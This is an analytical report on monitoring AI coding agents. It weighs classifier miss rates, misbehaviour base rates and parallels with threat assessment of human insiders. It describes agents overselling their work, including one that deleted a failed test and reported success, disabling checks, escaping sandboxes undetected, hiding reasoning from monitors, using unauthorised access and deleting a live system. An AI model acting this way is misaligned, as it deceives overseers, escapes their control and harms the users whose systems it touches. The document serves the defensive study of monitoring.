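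Auto mode's miss rate varies widely with the cases it is tested on. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding trajectories and shared some of them with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to attacks that Anthropic had never seen, where auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed.

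besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result from a test on 128 scenarios, which varied in how much an action could affect, how risky the environment was, and other factors. The agents took 253 actions, of which 142 went beyond their authority, and auto mode blocked only 27 of the 142. Some of the others never reached the classifier because the fixed rules let them through, but the classifier also missed 70% of the overreaching actions it was supposed to check.

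| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by employees | Not measured | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | 17% | Not measured |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% | Not measured |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements | 7% | Not given |
| 253 actions in 128 scenarios | 81% | 20% |

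Auto mode is most reliable at catching blatantly dangerous commands, such as sending secrets to an outside address. It does worse on actions that are fine only if the user has permitted them. A company would need to know which kind of case its own agents mostly produce before using a number from this table as their miss rate.

Good results can also come from the agent rather than the monitor. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and all 720 attempts on each model failed. Without auto mode or other safeguards, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time, so the test could hardly show what auto mode added.

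### How often coding agents misbehave

A company needs a base rate to estimate precision, but until recently few measurements of one existed. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), Zhang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce examined about 8,600 real sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

They looked for two kinds of behaviour, overselling and monitor evasion. An agent oversells its success if it makes misleading or overconfident statements about its work. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests. Monitor evasion means weakening a check or review without the user's permission, for example by switching off tests or merging code without authorisation.

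A language model judged each session using a rubric that contained a definition of the behaviour, a procedure for deciding and worked examples. The researchers gave Claude Fable a description of the behaviour and some annotated sessions to draft the rubric from, then reviewed and rewrote the draft by hand. The judge recorded whether the behaviour occurred, whether the decision was close, and whether the behaviour was severe. Behaviour counted as severe if it was flagrant (blatant and persistent, or with evidence of malicious intent) or had significant consequences, such as damage that is hard to reverse.

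| Sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

Chance can't explain the difference between the two collections. At SWE-chat's rate, Transluce's own sessions would have contained about 70 cases of severe monitor evasion. The users, tasks and models may all have differed. Researchers who study misbehaving agents may give clearer instructions or grant wider permissions, under which the same action would not count as evasion. Zhang warns against comparing models with this data because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. The same caution applies to comparing the two collections.

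The low rates in Transluce's sessions are some evidence that the judge rarely flags harmless sessions as severe. If it had wrongly flagged 1% of them, about 37 of Transluce's sessions would have appeared in each count. The cases in SWE-chat are therefore probably not mostly false alarms, unless harmless sessions there look more suspicious. The researchers worked hardest to avoid false positives in the severe cases, which may have made the judge miss some real ones.

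The rates in the two collections are close to the 2% and 0.1% base rates at which the earlier table compared detectors. A monitor that is tolerable for one group of users could therefore produce almost only false alarms for another. The comparison is rough because those detectors were meant to detect different kinds of harm.

### Measuring frequency with an imperfect judge

A judge that makes mistakes can still measure how common a behaviour is, provided someone knows how often it makes them. The correction is:

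true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

Suppose a judge has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, and flags 6.5% of sessions. The true share of sessions with misbehaviour is then (6.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 2%. But if the false positive rate is 6%, the true share is only 0.7%, and if it is 4%, the true share is 3.3%. When misbehaviour is rare, the estimate depends on knowing the false positive rate to within a fraction of a percentage point.

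In *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026), Hall and Thompson tested language models as judges of this kind, using agent records that human reviewers had already labelled. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best models caught nearly all cases in which an agent had cheated on its task and about 80% of those in which it had hidden its abilities. They concluded that such models are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not good enough when it is important to catch nearly every case.

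### Judgements from outside the companies

Most of the figures so far come from the companies that built the agents. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has examined one company's overall case for safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that catastrophic harm from known kinds of misalignment is likely to be mitigated. It rates mitigation as only "somewhat likely" for unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. The safeguards it describes include monitors that review sessions afterwards and classifiers that block actions.

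In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less to the safeguards. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one, and examples in the unpublished version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

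The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR had also tested Anthropic's monitors directly. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a researcher playing a misbehaving agent disabled or fooled them with modest effort, but monitors that also read the planning notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately. This is reassuring only if agents keep writing their plans where a monitor can read them.

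This may not last, according to evidence from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

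One of these properties is the need to reason in writing. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do so throughout very long texts. The institute has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

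In another test, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The test used a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all attempts that required the most complicated series of actions.

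This is a reason not to rely on actions alone. When a capable agent needs only a few ordinary-looking steps, its actions give a monitor less evidence, and reading the agent's reasoning has been the main way to make up for that. The result for complicated escapes is more favourable to action monitoring, probably because a longer series of actions provides more evidence.

### The sessions nobody flagged

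None of these companies can calculate the true recall of its monitoring in real use, because that requires knowing how many harmful sessions there were. Even Anthropic's 52 real overeager actions came only from cases that somebody noticed, when an employee refused the action or a later review flagged it. The actions nobody noticed may be the hardest for a classifier to detect.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a more serious example. During tests of their hacking skills, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it found a set that the search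 had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is better evidence than the first search provided, but four known incidents are a very small test. A search that catches only half of all incidents on average would still find all four about one time in sixteen.

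The January incident went unnoticed because of a gap in coverage. The monitor never received the transcripts, so its ability to judge sessions made no difference. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) therefore proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and check coverage separately from the monitors' ability to detect misbehaviour. The evaluators would also check whether the monitors can be trusted, which matters when a company uses its own models to watch one another. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

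A second source of reports can give a rough estimate of how many incidents a monitor misses. Suppose a monitor finds 80 real incidents in a month, users report 50, and 40 are on both lists. The monitor found 40 of the users' 50, or 80%. If the two lists are independent, it also found about 80% of all incidents, so the total is about 100. The lists contain 90 different incidents, so about ten are on neither.

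OpenAI made such a comparison in March and reported that its monitor had flagged everything employees had reported on their own, and more. The same arithmetic would put the number of missed incidents at zero. This estimate is too low because the two lists aren't statistically independent, as employees and monitors both tend to notice conspicuous misbehaviour. User responses are another source. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes having a reasoning model search them for unknown failures, which could reveal problems that no monitor was looking for. This would work less well for overselling, since a user who believes a false report has no reason to complain.

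The most direct check is to read a random sample of the sessions that nobody flagged. If a company reads 1,000 of them and finds nothing, the true rate of missed harm could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 sessions per million. At 20 minutes each, reading that sample would take one person about two months. Companies will therefore want language models to do the reading, but these also make mistakes. Hall and Thompson recount how METR used them to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. METR found that the reviewing model often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

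## Which parts of threat assessment carry over to AI agents

Companies now monitor what their agents do, but that doesn't show that lessons from assessing stalkers and school shooters apply to software. People in computer security have already tried monitoring the behaviour of programs and employees.

### Earlier attempts in computer security

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues tried to detect break-ins from the order of a program's actions. They took the idea from the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones, rather than from threat assessment. A program makes a system call whenever it needs the operating system to do something, such as open a file. They recorded which calls normally followed one another within a short window, then looked for combinations that never occurred in normal use.

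They mainly tested sendmail, a program that delivers email. Their 112 test messages produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 patterns, so normal behaviour was easy to describe. With a window of six calls, successful attacks on sendmail produced mismatches in 0.3% to 4.2% of comparisons. But an innocent fault, in which two accounts kept forwarding mail to each other, produced 1.8%, more than some attacks did. An alarm threshold low enough to catch every attack would have flagged the fault too. The researchers didn't set a threshold, so the experiment gives no false positive rate.

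The method suited sendmail because the program does a few things over and over. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) later recorded normal behaviour in a live user environment as well. An AI agent's work varies far more than sendmail's, and *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that many security teams struggle to establish what normal agent activity looks like. Forrest and colleagues expected to miss an intruder who used someone else's account, since the programs would behave normally. An agent that logs in with a colleague's password presents the same problem.

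Shaw and Sellers's *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* describes how employees come to spy on, sabotage or attack their own organisations. The pathway has four elements, in roughly chronological order: personal predispositions, stress, concerning behaviour, and a poor response from the organisation. In a study the paper cites of insiders who attacked computer systems, 80% had already come to their employer's attention through lateness, arguments, security violations or similar behaviour. Signs of planning were less common, and in the financial sector they were noticeable in 37% of attacks.

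Like the figures for active shooters, these come only from people who attacked, so they can't show how many late or argumentative employees never harmed anyone.

Shaw and Sellers's most distinctive point is that an employer's response can increase the danger. One former chief information officer who hacked his old company said that being humiliated by its security staff had motivated him. In one set of cases, dismissed employees committed more than 80% of the sabotage. This doesn't prove that dismissal caused it, because employers may dismiss the people who already worry them most.

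### Comparing agents with insiders

Several recent works describe AI agents as insiders, meaning they have authorised access to an organisation's systems. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Microsoft expands Project Perception to police AI agents* that Microsoft uses the term "agentic insiders". Microsoft's *Insider risk management for agents* (2026) describes a planned risk score based on what agents do.

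Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*. They want the US government to adapt its insider programmes to AI models by testing the models, monitoring them continuously and setting out when to withdraw their access. One existing measure they cite, engaging with employees who seem to be on a path to a damaging act, is close to threat assessment. They call the insider risks from AI models and people "functionally indistinguishable", which is too strong because much of their evidence comes from staged tests. They acknowledge that such tests don't necessarily show how models behave in real use.

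*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the human analogy "precise" and argues that no test before deployment can detect an insider agent. But the claim about testing follows from the paper's definition of an insider agent, which covers only agents that behave correctly under evaluation and diverge later. Other agents may misbehave both during evaluation and after deployment.

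One experienced investigator quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) called the analogy with human attackers "more restrictive than helpful", because investigators can interpret a person's behaviour in the context of money, law and ideology, which a rogue AI lacks. Bollinger and colleagues reply that an agent working inside an institution does have a context, including its task, its access and the people it serves.

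All of these comparisons start from insiders or computer attackers. No published author appears to have made the fuller comparison with threat assessment for public figures and schools. OpenAI adopted trajectory monitoring because of its own incidents, so its decision doesn't independently support the analogy.

### The argument in four premises

The case for treating agents as threat assessors treat people depends on four premises:

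1. Visible steps come before the harm.
2. Those steps are better evidence of harm than the input is.
3. The steps come early enough for someone to intervene.
4. Responding to false alarms is affordable.

### Visible steps before harm

Most of the attackers that researchers have studied did something noticeable beforehand, but investigators often had to reconstruct this behavior from interviews, and many attackers skipped stages. An agent's log can record every tool call as it happens, which is a large advantage as long as the logs reach the monitor. Anthropic overlooked its January incident because the logs didn't reach the monitor.

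An agent doesn't need a grievance or a long plan to do harm. Bollinger and colleagues report that in December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, working on a routine bug fix, deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. A monitor designed to detect a build-up might have flagged nothing before the deletion.

The lack of a motive does not rule out this kind of monitoring. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that the risks from scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, may not arise if an agent has no motivation. The safety case it discusses therefore assumes that the AI is misaligned and evaluates whether monitoring and controls would detect its actions. A monitor can make the same assumption and look for the later stages of the pathway without knowing whether anything corresponds to the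 earlier ones.

| Stage for people | Possible counterpart for agents | Evidence or guess |
|---|---|---|
| Grievance | A restriction that prevents the agent from finishing its task | Guess. Restrictions do precede some misconduct, but nothing shows that they work like a grievance |
| Ideation | Written reasoning about getting round the restriction | Evidence from OpenAI's incidents, though agents don't always write such reasoning |
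| Research and planning | Searching for passwords or probing a sandbox | Evidence from incidents, but ordinary work can look the same |
| Preparation | Disguising a password, copying files or drafting a phishing email | Evidence from incidents and artificial sessions |
| Breach | Using access that nobody granted | Evidence from incidents |
| Attack | Publishing, deleting or sending something without permission | Evidence from incidents |
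| Movement through the stages in order | The same order within a session | Guess. Case reports can't show how common it is |

When a user misuses an agent, the pathway model fits the user better than the agent. Someone who divides a hacking campaign among several accounts has a motive and a plan, and may spend weeks preparing. The agent may receive only a series of small programming jobs.

### Steps compared with inputs

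Threat assessors came to rely less on profiles and spoken threats, but neither closely resembles an AI agent's input. The nearest equivalent of a profile is the type of model or task. A threat comes from the person being assessed, so it is most like an agent's own statement that it intends to break a rule. So the finding that people who threaten politicians are often not the ones who approach them is no reason to distrust a filter that checks an agent's input for planted instructions.

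The premise that actions are better evidence than content has to be tested on agents, and whether it holds depends on the problem. In Pramod and colleagues' experiments, actions were much better than content for judging whether an agent had obeyed a prompt injection, but no better for detecting decomposition attacks. When a user asks how to make a chemical weapon, the request itself is excellent evidence.

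An agent's actions are also ambiguous, because a good coding agent retries failed commands, searches for missing information and sets up access to the systems it needs. A person has few innocent reasons to keep trying a celebrity's locked door, but an agent that keeps retrying a database connection may only be waiting for the database to restart.

Bollinger and colleagues suggest asking whether authorised actions are "proportionate and appropriate for the assigned task". Three specialists they interviewed thought the most reliable signs were doing far more than a task requires and using great skill for a trivial goal. But the specialists were considering how to tell an autonomous AI from a person misusing one, not how to tell harmful sessions from harmless ones. None of them knew of a confirmed attack by a fully autonomous AI to test their views against. A diligent agent may also do more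 than it was asked without causing harm.

### Time to intervene

Planning for a shooting can take months, which gives friends and police time to compare what they know, but an AI agent can open a password file and send it elsewhere in seconds.

For agents, though, the number of steps matters more than how long they take, because software can hold each tool call until a monitor has read it. Threat assessors cannot pause a suspect this way between steps such as buying a gun and boarding a bus.

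This advantage disappears if a person has to notice the problem first. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix, in which detection and response took an average of 15 hours. In that time, an agent could finish the attack and delete the evidence. The monitor therefore has to recognise the danger from the steps taken so far and be able to pause the agent without waiting for a person. The models tested on *PreAct-Bench* could rarely recognise the danger from the first 40% of the preparatory steps.

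### The cost of false alarms

Pausing an agent is usually even less of a burden than the conversation that starts a school's inquiry, and it doesn't put anyone's education or liberty at risk.

Monitoring AI agents can produce far more alarms than threat assessment of people does. If a monitor wrongly flagged 5,000 sessions a day and a person needed three minutes to check each one, checking them would take 250 hours a day. Most alarms therefore need an automatic first response, as in Claude Code's auto mode. A mistaken response does little harm if it affects only the agent, but suspending the user's account could stop someone from working, so it needs much stronger evidence.

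Companies can learn more from false alarms than schools can, because they can find out what might have happened without the intervention. A company can copy a paused session into an isolated environment with fake passwords and let it continue. If it runs 20 copies and none steals the passwords, the alarm was probably false, although the agent could still steal them in up to 14% of runs. The agent might also behave differently because it recognises the environment as a test.

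Randomised trials are also much easier to run with AI agents than in schools, since a large company could randomly assign thousands of flagged sessions to different responses in a day. Serious harm may still be too rare to measure, but attempts to cross a boundary would provide plenty of data.

### Identity and copies

A threat assessor keeps a file on a person, whose grievances and habits last for months. An agent may start each session with no memory of the previous one. A file on "the agent" would then mean little, so a company has to decide what connects the incidents. If a user keeps dividing an attack into small jobs, the file should be on the user. If agents working for many users go wrong after reading the same web page, it should be on the page. If they go wrong without a common user or source, the cause may be the model version or its instructions.

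Copies of a model also share its faults. A company that finds one dangerous employee learns little about the others, but if it finds that an agent disguises passwords, it has a reason to check every session that uses the same model. Investigating one session can therefore reveal a weakness in many others, but that weakness can also cause failures in thousands of sessions at once. A million sessions are also less informative than a million different people, because they provide excellent evidence about one model, but that evidence may not apply to its replacement.

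### A blocked agent looking for access

Suppose a database refuses a connection to an agent compiling a monthly sales report, and the agent tries twice more before reading the documentation. The company should log this and let the agent continue. Databases refuse connections for many harmless reasons, and three failed attempts with the same cause are not three independent signs of danger.

Next, the agent searches the project folder for another way in, then other folders on the machine. Once it starts looking for passwords outside the project, the monitor should ask the user whether the agent is supposed to have access. The answer provides information that isn't in the log. Asking may also remove the cause of the problem, much as a school team tries to settle the quarrel behind a threat. If the user arranges permission to read the sales figures, the agent no longer needs to look for a password.

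If the agent instead finds a colleague's password and tries to log in with it, the monitor should pause the session before the login runs. The user's approval isn't enough, because the password belongs to someone else, so the database's owner should decide whether to allow the login.

Suppose the owner refuses, and the agent then disguises the password to get it past a scanner or starts a second agent with fewer restrictions. The monitor should stop the session, and the company should cancel any passwords the agent has seen, keep the log and check other sessions for the same behaviour. An innocent explanation is much less likely after an explicit refusal. Stopping an agent halfway through changing a system can cause damage, so the company also needs a way to undo unfinished work.

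A monitor shouldn't wait for an agent to go through these steps before responding. If the agent's first command would delete the sales database, the monitor should pause the command at once. The right response depends on the evidence of misconduct, but also on the harm the next action could do and whether anyone could reverse it.

Weak evidence can justify a pause. If a pause wastes $5 of someone's time and a password theft would cost $50,000, pausing is worthwhile when the chance of theft is above 1 in 10,000, assuming the pause always prevents the theft. If the reviewer refuses only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, the chance has to be above about 1 in 1,360. A careless reviewer therefore makes pauses less valuable even when the monitor is accurate.

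### Retraining and concealment

After an incident, a company can retrain the model and correct every copy at once, but the training may remove the warning signs without stopping the misconduct.

In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI demonstrated this with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. A second model monitored its written reasoning and could often spot the cheating, because the first model wrote openly about what it was doing. The researchers then penalised the first model during training when the monitor found such thoughts. With enough of this training, the model learned to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning while continuing to cheat.

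That result came from training against a monitor of reasoning, so it doesn't directly show what happens when developers train against a monitor of actions. Later in 2025, Jacob Drori and colleagues found that penalising only a model's outputs could also make its reasoning look safer than its behaviour. One explanation is that a model trained to produce safe-looking answers also learns to produce safe-looking reasoning. Training an agent on alarms about its actions could therefore make its reasoning less useful as evidence, even if no one trains on the reasoning itself.

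Shaw and Sellers warn that a harsh response can push an employee towards sabotage. Retraining an AI agent can also make the problem worse, even if the agent doesn't resent the punishment. Training strengthens whatever behaviour avoids the penalty, and hiding the misconduct may avoid it as effectively as stopping.

Companies can still retrain agents after incidents. They can also correct unclear instructions and reward agents for reporting that they are blocked. To check whether misconduct has really declined, they can keep a separate monitor whose verdicts never enter training. Even that monitor can lose its value if developers repeatedly choose whichever version of the model triggers the fewest alarms.

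### Limiting permissions by design

Input screening and action monitoring both leave the agent able to do damage and rely on a separate check to catch the problem in time. A third approach is to give the agent only the access its task requires, which computer scientists call the principle of least privilege. The coding agent in the billing example could not have stolen the passwords if it had been unable to open the files containing them. It also could not have sent them to a stranger if its web requests had been limited to approved addresses.

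Permission limits work whether the cause is a planted instruction, a mistake or a hidden goal, because nobody has to infer what the agent intends. They can also stop the first harmful step. In the Amazon Web Services case, an agent without permission to delete the live system could not have caused the outage that way.

Limits can also prevent useful work. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL, a system that plans an agent's steps from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text, and controls where data can go. It completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with security guarantees against prompt injection, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That loss is modest for a bank, but it might annoy a programmer, who may respond by granting the agent broad permissions. Limits that are too tight also block agents more often, and blocked agents look for other ways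 to finish their tasks.

Limits can also make monitoring easier. Forrest and colleagues could recognise unusual behaviour because sendmail normally did so little, and an agent with narrow permissions similarly has a narrower range of normal behaviour. If a reporting agent is allowed to read only one database, an attempt to open another is a much clearer warning than the same attempt by an agent with access to everything. Limits need monitoring because people sometimes set them up incorrectly, as happened when Anthropic's models were left connected to the internet during tests.

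An agent can do harm using only the access its job requires. An agent that sends invoices can send them to the wrong customers, and an agent that edits tests can delete one and report that it passed. Removing those permissions would stop the agents from doing their jobs, so someone still has to check what they did.
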